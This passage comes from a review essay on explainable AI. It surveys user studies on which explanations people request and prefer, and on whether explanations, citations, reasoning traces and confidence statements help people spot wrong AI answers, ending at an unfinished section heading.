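| Purpose | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing trust after an incident | 23.9% | "Was anyone hurt?" |
| Learning what the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | "How often can you detect road signs?" |
| Testing a theory about what happened | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
| Contesting a decision | 18.5% | "Why did you advance when there was a car in front of us?" |
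| Understanding the car's situation | 15.5% | "Was the light green when you turned?" |

Many of these questions are about process, far more than in the experiment with Theta. One likely reason is that the passengers had nowhere else to look. Anyone can check Brazil's population in an encyclopaedia, but only the car, or someone with access to its records, can explain why it braked. Some passengers also used questions to ask the car to slow down, and one offered it help, asking, "How can I help you?"

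A typical main question led to three or four more. One participant asked why the car had moved into the centre lane, and learned that it was avoiding a vehicle behind. The participant then asked whether that vehicle had been too close, whether it had hit the car, and whether the car could have used the right-hand lane instead. Some of these questions arose only because the video showed just the view ahead. Still, someone writing an explanation in advance could hardly have anticipated all of them.

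Participants asked few or no questions after the uneventful drives, so Molaei and colleagues left those videos out of a second experiment. In that experiment, 83 people saw only crashes and near-crashes, and a language model answered their questions. People who first read a description of the event and could then ask questions understood the car's decisions better than people who could only ask. Participants in the first study had often struggled to ask comprehensive questions, and a description gives people something to ask about.

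### Questions about a game

In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017) studied 20 students who already knew StarCraft II well. In this strategy game, players build bases and armies and fight for territory. The students worked in pairs, watching a replay of a 16-minute match to assess one of the players, whom the researchers falsely described as an AI. The researchers counted the questions that partners asked each other.

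Of 202 questions, 148 were about what was happening, such as "Is the human building any new stuff now?" Only 21, about 10 per cent, were about why the player had or had not done something. Two pairs asked 140 of the questions, but the other eight pairs showed the same pattern, with 45 "what" questions and only five "why" questions out of 62. About half of all the "why" questions followed a surprise, such as a large army standing idle in a corner. Two pairs who said the play was standard asked none.

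This seems to contradict the practitioners at IBM, who put "why" at the top. One difference is that the students were asking each other. A partner might have noticed what the player was building, but could only guess at the reason. The students also had to keep up with a game in which professionals perform several hundred actions a minute, and it is hard to ask why something happened without first knowing that it happened.

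Professional commentators on such matches also concentrate on what is happening. About half of their explanations in two matches the researchers analysed were of this kind. Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2018), in *What Should Be in an XAI Explanation?*, take this as evidence that the students' questions were typical, and suggest that explanation systems for such games could imitate commentators. But commentators don't know what the players are thinking either, so the similarity may partly reflect what both groups were able to know.

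Someone who comes back to an agent after it has opened 31 web pages is in a similar position to these students. They may need a short account of what the agent did before they can ask a useful question about why.

### Why people ask for less than they say they want

Interview questions often suggest the wish they are meant to measure. For example, before the Theta experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked them, among other questions, whether it would be useful to know how ChatGPT arrives at its answers. Answering no might make a participant sound careless.

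In the same study, showing participants example prompts led ChatGPT to give sources more often. At first, participants rarely asked for sources, and ChatGPT gave them in 17 of 48 tasks. The researchers then showed participants some example prompts, including one that asked for an explanation with supporting sources. When participants repeated the tasks, ChatGPT gave sources in 30 of 47.

Being observed may also affect whether people open sources. Participants who thought aloud on a video call with a researcher clicked on sources in 64 per cent of cases. In the online experiment with Theta, where nobody was watching, participants did so in 26 per cent. Of the 308 online participants, 189 never opened a source. Yet 29 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when it came without sources. Some people evidently want sources even if they don't read them.

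Asking and checking also take effort. Participants spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they had sources but did not open them. In the StarCraft study, the pair that asked the most questions (89) took just over an hour on the 16-minute match. One of the two pairs that asked only one question took 21 minutes. Finding the answers could be laborious even for experienced players. One pair moved around the map seven times to find out what a player was building, although they could have found this in a menu with two clicks.

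Users may ask for sources, rather than for how the system reached its answer, because sources make the answer easier to check. A reader can confirm Brazil's population on a reliable page, but a reader given an account of how the system found the figure would still have to decide whether the account was true and whether the method was any good.

Some users treat sources as an explanation of how the system produced its answer. One of the ChatGPT users considered a citation an explanation in itself, because it implies that the information came from the cited source. That inference can be wrong, and it would have been in the Theta experiment, where Kim and colleagues combined the text of ChatGPT's answers with links from another service, Perplexity. The links were real and relevant, but they had played no part in producing the text.

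### When people do not ask

Search engines have chosen and ranked results for decades without most people asking how. For *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations* (2024), Juneja, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 people in the United States with no technical background. When first asked what would improve their searches, participants suggested previews of websites, fuller descriptions, images and signs that a source was credible, but nobody spontaneously asked for an explanation of the results.

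The researchers then introduced the idea of an explanation, with examples. Two participants never really grasped it. Most of the others could see some use for it, depending on the search. Participants had also rated how helpful explanations would be for different kinds of search in a survey before the interviews:

| Kind of search | Not helpful | Somewhat helpful | Very helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
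| A question with one clear answer, such as an election date | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| An open-ended question, such as what to do in Seattle | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Learning about a topic, such as a war | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Advice or instructions | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Finding a product or service | 2 | 4 | 6 |

In the interviews, participants wanted explanations mostly for complex or critical tasks. One would want to know why a search engine returned a website for a question about blood pressure, but would not care how it picked a cake recipe. Another wanted explanations for places and products because "I actually have to go to those places". One participant never second-guessed the results of everyday searches.

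Even the explanations they did want were often about credibility, such as whether a source was reputable or whether somebody had paid for its position. Juneja and colleagues defined an explanation broadly, as any feature that makes the system easier to understand, so the high ratings in the table do not show that people wanted the ranking algorithm explained.

When results looked irrelevant, participants usually reworded the search. This is often sensible, because a new search takes a few seconds and may solve the problem, whereas someone who read an explanation of the bad results would still have to search again. Chatbot users can also reword their requests, so a company will see some of their dissatisfaction only as repeated requests.

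Andrea Bunt, Matthew Lount and Catherine Lauzon had found a similar lack of interest in *Are Explanations Always Important?* (2012), a study of everyday software that adapts to its users and whose mistakes have minor consequences. The 21 people they interviewed tended to think an explanation wouldn't be worth the effort of viewing it. Another 14 people then kept a diary for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7 per cent of their entries.

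Whether users want an explanation can depend as much on timing as on the task. Dhanorkar and colleagues report that developers who use coding agents, which write and change software, rarely watch the agent live but review its work afterwards. Someone who ignores an agent's running commentary may still want a good record of what it did. An explanation can also interrupt the user's work, and a designer of a medical imaging tool told Liao and colleagues that doctors cared most about not having their workflow broken.

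### When is it worth checking?

These findings fit the account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), where Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI system's answer against what they expect to gain from it. People who accept an answer without checking are therefore not necessarily lazy or credulous. In five experiments with 731 participants, most of which involved solving a maze with help from a simulated AI, over-reliance varied with the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake.

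In its simplest form, the account says that checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that checking would reveal an error, *L* is the loss it would prevent, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose the traveller in the hotel example thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance of finding something wrong with the booking, and that the wrong hotel would waste €60 in fares and time. The expected benefit of checking is then €3. Nobody would read 31 web pages for that, but almost anyone would read one sentence.

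On this account, people want more explanation for medical searches because *L* is large, and less for election dates because *p* is small. It also suggests that an explanation is more likely to reduce over-reliance if it makes the answer easier to check. A long explanation may make checking more work, since the user has to read it and then still check the answer.

Its weakness is that people have to estimate all three quantities, and they often estimate badly. Penney and colleagues make this point with information foraging theory, which compares people looking for information to animals looking for food. According to the theory, people choose where to look based on how much effort they expect it to take and how valuable they expect the information to be. In the StarCraft study, conspicuous events drew participants' attention away from important ones. Dodge and colleagues report that participants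 seldom noted the players' scouting once the fighting began, although important scouting continued.

The chance of error is probably the hardest of the three to judge, because a wrong answer can look normal. A question may also require knowledge the user doesn't have. For example, the traveller can't ask why the agent rejected a hotel it never mentioned.

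## Which explanations do users say are useful?

People who compare explanations often favour one that covers why the system didn't give the result they expected. They also like references and being told what the system treated as important. They do not consistently prefer short explanations. Text unrelated to how the system produced its answer can also raise their ratings.

### How people explain things to one another

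In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He argued that developers of explainable systems should start from how people explain things to one another. He described everyday explanations as contrastive, selective and social.

Explanations are contrastive because someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else, even if they don't name the alternative. Researchers call this alternative the *foil*. If the traveller asks "Why the Garden?", the foil may be the Harbour, and then the answer is the Garden's location. If the foil is a rented flat, the answer is that the traveller asked for a hotel.

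People's explanations are selective because every event has far more causes than anyone wants to hear about. For example, the agent chose the Garden partly because the hotel's website was working that day. People normally mention only one or two causes, and knowing the foil helps them decide which to mention. Both hotels are in Lisbon, so nothing about Lisbon can explain the choice between them.

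Explanations are social because one person gives them to another, often in conversation, and adapts them to what the other person already knows. A traveller who used to live in Lisbon doesn't need to hear how far the Harbour is from the old town.

Miller's evidence is mostly about how people explain things to each other. People may not want the same kind of explanation from software, and experiments with contrastive explanations have had mixed results.

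### Childcare places and phone contracts

Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, compared two ways of explaining a decision tree, a model that classifies a case through a series of questions about it. The basic explanation listed the facts that led to the result. The contrastive explanation began with what a person might have expected. In one example, the system gave priority to a child who already had good childcare, although such children are much more likely to go on a waiting list (54 per cent) than to get a priority place (11 per cent). The contrastive explanation first stated this difference, then added that children like this one, with average health and parents in a challenging employment situation, almost always get priority.

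Of the 83 participants, 41 judged childcare cases and 42 judged predictions about whether customers would leave a telecoms company. They guessed each result, saw the system's prediction, and then compared the two explanations side by side.

| Preference | Childcare (205 judgements) | Telecoms (252 judgements) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanation | 112 (55%) | 117 (46%) |
| Basic explanation | 45 (22%) | 78 (31%) |
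| Both | 13 (6%) | 11 (4%) |
| Neither | 35 (17%) | 46 (18%) |

In the telecoms cases, people preferred the contrastive explanation only when the prediction differed from their own guess. In the childcare cases, they preferred it either way, but those who had guessed correctly found more of it irrelevant, misleading or contradictory. Explaining why an expectation was wrong presumably doesn't help someone much if they never had that expectation.

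The contrastive explanations were also twice as long, averaging 60 words against 29, and earlier research had found that people generally prefer longer explanations. Length does not explain all the results, though. In the telecoms cases, participants preferred the basic explanation by 20 to 14 over the type of contrastive explanation used when the result was unsurprising but one factor had an unexpected effect. The experiment also favoured contrastive explanations somewhat, because Maruf and colleagues picked the cases where the prediction clashed most strongly with a plausible expectation. They derived those expectations from the data, not from the participants' own guesses.

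In a second experiment, 89 people imagined that they were patients whose risk of heart disease an AI system had predicted. They had to choose at least three of six follow-up questions to help them understand the system's reasoning, change the prediction or keep it as it was. The question of what would have to change to get a different prediction was the most popular for understanding the reasoning and for changing the prediction, and the second most popular for keeping it. The question closest to Miller's account, why the system had *not* made a different prediction, came third for understanding the reasoning, fourth for changing the prediction and last for keeping it.

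IBM's practitioners had reported very few user questions about how to change a result, but this experiment suggests that people do want this explanation when someone offers it. They did not want many explanations, though, and went on to a fourth question in only 5 per cent of cases.

### A pancake robot and a rescue drone

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested explanations of actions by belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Unlike agents built on language models, these agents have explicit goals, plans for reaching the goals and conditions for choosing between plans, all written by a programmer. As with MYCIN, software can generate an explanation from the same structure that produced the action.

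In one of Winikoff's examples, an agent fetches its own staff card so that it can get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation of this step has six parts, including that a colleague with a better coffee machine is out. If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of borrowing one, the software gives a contrastive explanation, which keeps only the two parts that bear on that choice. These are that the agent had a card and that it preferred using its own. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated plans, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length even as the full explanations grew beyond ten parts.

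Winikoff then surveyed people online about a robot making pancakes and a drone helping with search and rescue. After excluding those who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust, he analysed 104 responses. Participants compared full and contrastive explanations in six scenarios, including these four:

| What the system did | Reason in the contrastive explanation | Some of what the full explanation added | Preferred |
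|---|---|---|---|
| The robot took ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients were at home | It wanted to make pancakes | Contrastive |
| The robot mixed the ingredients by hand | It had no mixer | It wanted to make pancakes | Contrastive |
| The robot flipped the pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | The first side was ready | Full |
| The drone flew towards a charging station | It was not at the charging station | Its battery was low | Full |

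Participants showed no significant preference in the other two scenarios. Where people preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one had left out the reason they probably wanted. Winikoff suggests that the spatula explanation failed because its foil was tossing the pancake in the air, which participants may never have considered. The drone's foil was charging the battery immediately, but a person watching the drone fly off would be more likely to wonder why it was not helping the rescuers. A short explanation is therefore risky when the software has to guess the foil. Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil.

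Before making these comparisons, participants had gone through the scenarios with full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Those who saw contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who saw full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but the two groups gave similar ratings for quality and level of detail. In the spatula and charging scenarios, people who saw full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw no explanation, even though these were the two scenarios in which participants preferred the full explanation. People can evidently like an explanation that makes them less sure of the system, so preference scores don't measure trust.

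### What the agent thinks matters to the user

An earlier survey found a clearer preference. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) asked people to imagine a phone assistant that buys them a bus ticket home without asking, although they usually walk or cycle. Participants ranked five explanations of why the assistant bought the ticket.

The most popular explanation gave three reasons for taking the bus: no bicycle was available, there was money for a ticket, and the bus was faster than walking, with speed being what the assistant believed mattered most to the user. An explanation that gave only the last reason was less popular, as was a longer one that added the assistant's goal and the link between the ticket and the bus ride. The explanation that mentioned only the bicycle and the money was among the least popular. Overall, including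 what the assistant valued multiplied the odds of a higher ranking by about 11.

The exact figure means little because it comes from a single scenario. But the favourite explanation contains what the traveller in the hotel example needed. If the agent said, "I chose the Garden because it is central, which I believe matters most to you," the traveller could correct that assumption.

### The truth and the whole truth

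*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two ways an explanation can fall short. An explanation is *sound* to the extent that each part of it is true of the system, and *complete* to the extent that it covers the whole system. "I chose the Garden because it is central" is sound but incomplete. If the agent falsely claimed to have scored every hotel for comfort, the explanation would be unsound, however much else it covered. A faithful explanation must be sound, but a sound explanation can still leave out whatever decided the result.

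Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people song recommendations with explanations on paper, and after each song asked why they thought the system had chosen it. The recommender found listeners with similar tastes, looked up the artists they played most, and used 100 decision trees to choose songs by those artists. The researchers made explanations less sound by replacing the 100 trees in them with one approximate tree or a single rule about one feature, such as loudness. They made explanations less complete by showing fewer of the similar listeners and leaving out material such as a diagram of the whole process.

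| Soundness | Completeness | How participants responded |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores for understanding, and mostly high trust |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly among the lowest scores for understanding |
| High | Low | Some of the worst scores for understanding |
| Low | High | Second-best average understanding and the best ratings for benefit against effort, but the least trust |

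The people who received the most information understood the system best, and most of them trusted their explanations. The researchers had expected the medium version to work best. Those with the oversimplified explanation became suspicious when it kept giving the same reason. One said about loudness, "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that". These participants also rated their explanations as incomplete, although the explanations were as complete as any in the study, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong without being able to tell what.

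Detailed explanations also had drawbacks. People given highly sound explanations raised more than twice as many questions and uncertainties as the others, and they looked at the diagram of the overall process less often than the group with the single rule. Even a full list of the song features the system used did not prevent misunderstanding. Every participant assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice.

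These results are suggestive at best, because each group had only four or five people. The participants spent up to two hours learning how a system worked, which may explain why the results seem to conflict with Miller's view that people want one or two causes. That view applies most naturally to questions about a single event. A traveller who wants to know why the agent rejected the Harbour needs only one cause, but may want to know much more about how the agent chooses if they use it every week.

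One compromise is to show a summary first and more detail on request, which some participants asked for in *Seeing the Reasoning*, an online experiment with 68 people (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026). They also wanted separate steps so that they could see where an answer went wrong. But showing the reasoning with the answer, after a delay or only when the user pressed a button made no significant difference to trust, confidence or acceptance of the answer. The experiment used six short factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the West Coast, so there may have been too little reasoning for the timing to matter.

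Users may be less satisfied when the software decides when to explain. In *Less or More* (2025), a study of explanations on very small devices, people were no more satisfied with the AI's recommendations when the software chose when to show explanations than when it showed none. They were significantly more satisfied when the same kind of explanation was always shown.

### References

Wang and colleagues compared language model answers that had no explanation, step-by-step reasoning, or references at the end. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) reports that users were most satisfied with the references. This fits the Theta experiment, in which participants asked for sources more often than for an account of the process.

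However, people may like references without using them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot's answers came with zero, one or five citations. Participants reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations reported less trust. They may have found that the sources were irrelevant, or they may have checked because they already had doubts.

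References therefore seem to reassure people partly by their presence, which is a reason to treat users' satisfaction with them cautiously. They can still be useful, because a reader who opens a random citation can see that it is unrelated to the answer. A false account of the model's reasoning gives the reader no comparable source to check.

### A chatbot that states its aims

Some chatbots display a short statement before they reply, such as "I aim to be supportive and non-judgemental". Cox and colleagues tested how such statements affect people who ask for help with a personal problem. Their 234 participants described a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had caused difficult feelings, and received a suggestion for each.

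For one group, the chatbot first displayed "thinking" about empathy and emotional support for five seconds. For another, the text was about expert guidance and reliable knowledge. A third group saw no thinking. These were the average ratings:

| Rating | Emotional wording | Expert wording | No thinking shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth (1 to 7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Understanding and trust (0 to 100) | 65.36 | 71.62 | 61.72 |
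| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |

Compared with showing no thinking, emotional wording significantly raised warmth, and expert wording significantly raised understanding and trust. Participants' comments described the expert version as competent, but competence ratings did not differ significantly. The chatbot without thinking text also lacked the five-second pause that some participants in the other groups took as a sign of effort, so part of the benefit may have come from the wait.

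The statements could not have been a record of how the chatbot produced its suggestions. The researchers had a language model write one or two sentences about the chatbot's values and intentions, and they generated the suggestions with a separate prompt that was the same for all three groups. A chatbot could display the statement about expertise whether its advice was good or bad, or even if it gave none.

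Cox and colleagues instead treat such text as self-presentation, an idea from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a performance in which people manage the impression they make. Like a doctor's white coat, the statements tell the user what kind of help to expect. One participant said the text helped them be more open. Another said it "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources", but they believed this only because of a sentence that the researchers had told the model to write.

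The way an AI system presents itself can also backfire. Some participants found the emotional version patronising or fake. Others were disappointed because the "thinking" led them to expect more personal or sophisticated advice than they got.

### Uncertainty in long answers

Users often say they want to know how sure an AI system is. In a long answer, they also need to know which part is uncertain. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, asked 12 people who used language models every day to read three long answers, about a person, a historical event and a scientific topic. Participants highlighted anything that seemed doubtful and explained why. Their doubts ranged from single details to whole passages:

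| Where the doubt lay | Example |
|---|---|
| A word or detail | The timing of an event might be wrong |
| A sentence | The reader doubted a claim about what an event "marked" |
| A passage | The reader lacked the background to judge a section on past observations |
| A connection within a sentence | Someone's ancestry and upbringing might not belong together |
| A conflict between sentences | An object observed in 1054 was "first detected" in 1968 |

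A single confidence score for the whole answer would not distinguish between these doubts. A score for every sentence would miss the last kind, because each of the two sentences might look fine by itself. Participants sometimes struggled to decide how much text to highlight, or whether they were uncertain at all. Both very specific and vague details made them suspicious. When they knew little about a subject, they tended to doubt the whole text but couldn't single out a claim.

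Participants needed help that showed the most important doubts first, offered detail in layers and could be adjusted. Mei and colleagues built U-Lens, a system that groups doubtful content into items to inspect, ranks them, and gives each one some context and options for what to do next. In a test with 18 people who had limited capacity for checking, U-Lens made checking more efficient and less demanding than confidence cues did. Participants also felt better supported in judging doubtful content and deciding how to respond. The texts in the first study came from Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the errors of leading models may be rarer and harder to notice.

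Participants in Sun and colleagues' experiment said they valued statements of uncertainty, and one wrote that these had shown "how much I could trust the AI". But the statements contained no information about reliability, because the researchers had added a confident sentence, a hesitant one or nothing to the end of the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was correct. People accepted the answer 96 per cent of the time after a confident sentence and 84 per cent after a hesitant one.

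Confidence figures do not always attract users' attention, however. In Kulesza and colleagues' study of a music recommender, most participants could see a confidence figure for each song, but only two mentioned it. Participants were trying to work out why the system had chosen a song, which a figure such as "93% confident" does not explain.

### People with and without a background in AI

Most of these studies report averages, which can hide differences between users. In *The Who in Explainable AI* (2021), Upol Ehsan and colleagues compared people with and without a background in AI. Participants watched robots that behaved identically but explained their actions differently. One gave reasons in plain language, one only stated what it was doing, and one showed unexplained numbers from its decision process.

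People with and without an AI background both trusted the numbers more than was warranted, but for different reasons. Those with an AI background tended to associate numbers with logical reasoning and thought they could help diagnose problems. Those without one often could not interpret the numbers and took them as a sign of intelligence. The numbers were too poorly labelled for anyone, even people with technical knowledge, to work out why the robot had moved as it did.

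## Do the explanations users like help them spot wrong answers?

People often like an explanation because it makes an answer convincing, but a convincing explanation can lead them to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. Explanations help more when they contain something the user can check. Users do sometimes like the explanations that help them, and some of the experiments that seem to show a conflict between the two are too small to be conclusive.

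### Agreeing with the AI, right or wrong

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI systems in these experiments were usually much more accurate than the people they advised. In one experiment, people trying to recognise fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with help, but the system alone was right 87 per cent of the time. Anything that made people agree with such a system more often would have raised their scores, even if they had ignored the content of the explanations.

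Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI system about as accurate as the participants. Online workers judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered 20 questions from law-school admission tests. The system was right about 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the test questions. Some participants saw only its recommendation and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the review or a short argument for an answer.

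On beer reviews and test questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy changed little. On beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone and 89 per cent with the recommendation and confidence figure, which was better than the system's own score. They scored 88 per cent when they also saw highlighted phrases.

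For the book reviews, however, the explanations improved participants' accuracy when the system was wrong. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw it make obvious errors and learned to rely on it less.

Participants' opinions of the system did not reflect how much it helped them. In one version of the test questions, one group saw a written argument for the recommended answer and, when the system's confidence was low, another for its second choice. In this group, 63 per cent found the system's assistance useful, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. The two groups were about equally accurate.

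### Explanations that people can check

Two members of that team later proposed a reason for such results. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation (Fok and Weld, *In Search of Verifiability*, 2023). Suppose an AI system reports that a maze has a way out. Checking this without help could take a long time, but if the system draws the path, anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

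Highlighting parts of a source text can be useful for checking the answer to one question and nearly useless for another. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, one highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia can settle it. But the highlighted phrases in a film review may be full of praise while the rest of the review is damning, so someone checking whether the review is positive still has to read all of it.

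Whether an explanation helps also depends on the task. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to the recommended exit doesn't show that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that people would do better if they saw the shortest path to each exit. The hotel recommendation is a similar problem. If the explanation covers only the Garden, the traveller can confirm that hotel's price but can't tell whether another hotel would be better.

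To support their theory, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies and mark whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In all five tasks where the explanations did, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. That happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's recommendation and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified studies whose results were already known, so a prediction made in advance would be a stronger test.

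Whether users can verify an explanation also depends on what they know. A user can check a worked solution to a physics problem line by line only if they know enough physics.

### Five ways to present a science answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who knew some science but probably too little to check an AI system's answers themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, along with the AI system's answers. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

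Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw the full reasoning trace from DeepSeek R1, the model that had produced the answers, and a third saw a summary of that trace by another model. The fourth saw a post-hoc explanation by a further model, DeepSeek V3, which the researchers had told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The fifth saw arguments by DeepSeek V3 both for and against the answer.

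The main measure was false trust:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

The 25 people who saw reasoning traces judged 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. They accepted 75 of the right answers and 54 of the wrong ones, so 54 of the 129 answers they accepted were wrong, a false trust of 41.9 per cent. Someone who accepted every answer would have had a false trust of 50 per cent.

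| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

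The ratings in the last column show whether participants said the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes most often for the post-hoc explanation, although a different model had written it afterwards. They said yes least often for the trace, the only text in the experiment that the answering model had generated while working out its answer.

People also accepted the most wrong answers when they saw the post-hoc explanation. Their odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times those of people who saw arguments for and against (p = .017). This is the experiment's best evidence that people can like an explanation that misleads them.

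### Do the figures support the conclusions?

Traces helped people tell right answers from wrong in Palod and colleagues' study, although the researchers describe both traces and post-hoc explanations as persuasive but not informative. People accepted wrong answers at almost the same rate with a trace (54.0 per cent) as with no explanation (54.2 per cent), but they accepted many more of the right ones. The researchers also conclude that only the arguments for and against truly improved people's judgement, but people with traces did equally well. Both groups judged 60.4 per cent of answers correctly, compared with about 53 per cent for people with no explanation.

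False trust was highest with no explanation, although the paper also states that traces and post-hoc explanations increased it compared with no explanation. Both the summaries and the arguments for and against led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than they did without an explanation, although the paper claims that only the arguments did.

Most of the differences are also small for a study of this size. Judging by the percentages, people with no explanation accepted 52 of 96 wrong answers, and people with arguments for and against accepted 45 of 96. By the usual formula, an experiment would need about 730 wrong answers per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With four wrong answers per person, each group would need more than 180 people, and Palod and colleagues had 25.

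Their statistical analysis compares every other condition with arguments for and against. Only two of its 12 comparisons of how people judged the answers are significant. One is the result for post-hoc explanations. The other is that people judged answers more accurately with arguments for and against than with no explanation (p = .032), but a simpler comparison of the same percentages does not rule out that there was no difference. Accuracy with traces did not differ significantly from accuracy with arguments for and against (p = .933).

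It is also unclear how the arguments against an answer help. In an example from Palod and colleagues, the AI solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer lists mistakes someone might make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in one step, though the AI made none of them. A reader who can't do the integral can't tell that, so such arguments may work mainly as a general warning.

Warnings like this could even mislead people who don't need them. Participants who said they immediately knew the answer judged 80.0 per cent of the AI's answers correctly without an explanation, but only 61.5 per cent with arguments for and against. Participants who said they could not solve the problem did better with those arguments (56.7 per cent) than without an explanation (46.7 per cent). These subgroups are even smaller, so the figures are only suggestive.

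Participants accepted 86.7 per cent of answers when they called the trace helpful and 35.6 per cent when they called it unhelpful. Yet they judged fewer answers correctly when they called it helpful, 55.8 per cent compared with 66.7 per cent. With arguments for and against, they were right more often when they found the explanation helpful. Participants gave these ratings after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

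### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues had more data in their experiment with Theta, the fictitious AI system. Each percentage below is a share of 308 answers.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust (calculated from these figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 53.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 51.4% |
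| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 48.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 49.0% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so people who saw only the AI's answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Adding an explanation made people more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike, while adding sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

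False trust is a misleading measure of these explanations. It fell slightly when Theta explained its answers, from 53.8 to 51.4 per cent, even though people accepted more of the wrong answers. It fell because acceptance of right answers rose even more. A company that reported only false trust could present these explanations as a safety improvement, so it is better to also report the share of wrong answers that people accepted.

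People with sources but no explanation resisted wrong answers best, but they rated the answers as less justified than people who had both. Which format is more useful depends on how often the system is wrong. Theta was wrong half the time, and across right and wrong answers people scored 52.6 per cent with sources alone and 51.5 per cent with both. If Theta had been right nine times out of ten and people had reacted in the same way, they would have done better with the format they rated more highly, scoring 74.2 per cent with both and 69.2 per cent with sources alone.

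However, someone who accepted every answer from a system that was right nine times out of ten would also be right 90 per cent of the time. Fok and Weld therefore argue that researchers should not call reliance inappropriate just because an answer turned out to be wrong. Instead, researchers should ask whether the person had reason to expect the AI to do better than the person could. On this view, accepting an occasional wrong answer from a very accurate system can be sensible.

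In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source gave the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had sources but didn't click. Many people who clicked still got the answer wrong, even though the sources were mostly accurate, which users can't count on elsewhere. People chose whether to click, so some of those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

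People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. One explanation said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People still accepted 69.7 per cent of these answers, compared with 83.3 per cent when the explanation for a wrong answer was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance and in only three questions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

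A better-written explanation might therefore be more dangerous when the answer is wrong. If a company removed the contradictions from explanations without correcting the answers, users would probably be more satisfied and catch fewer errors.

### Finding the faulty step

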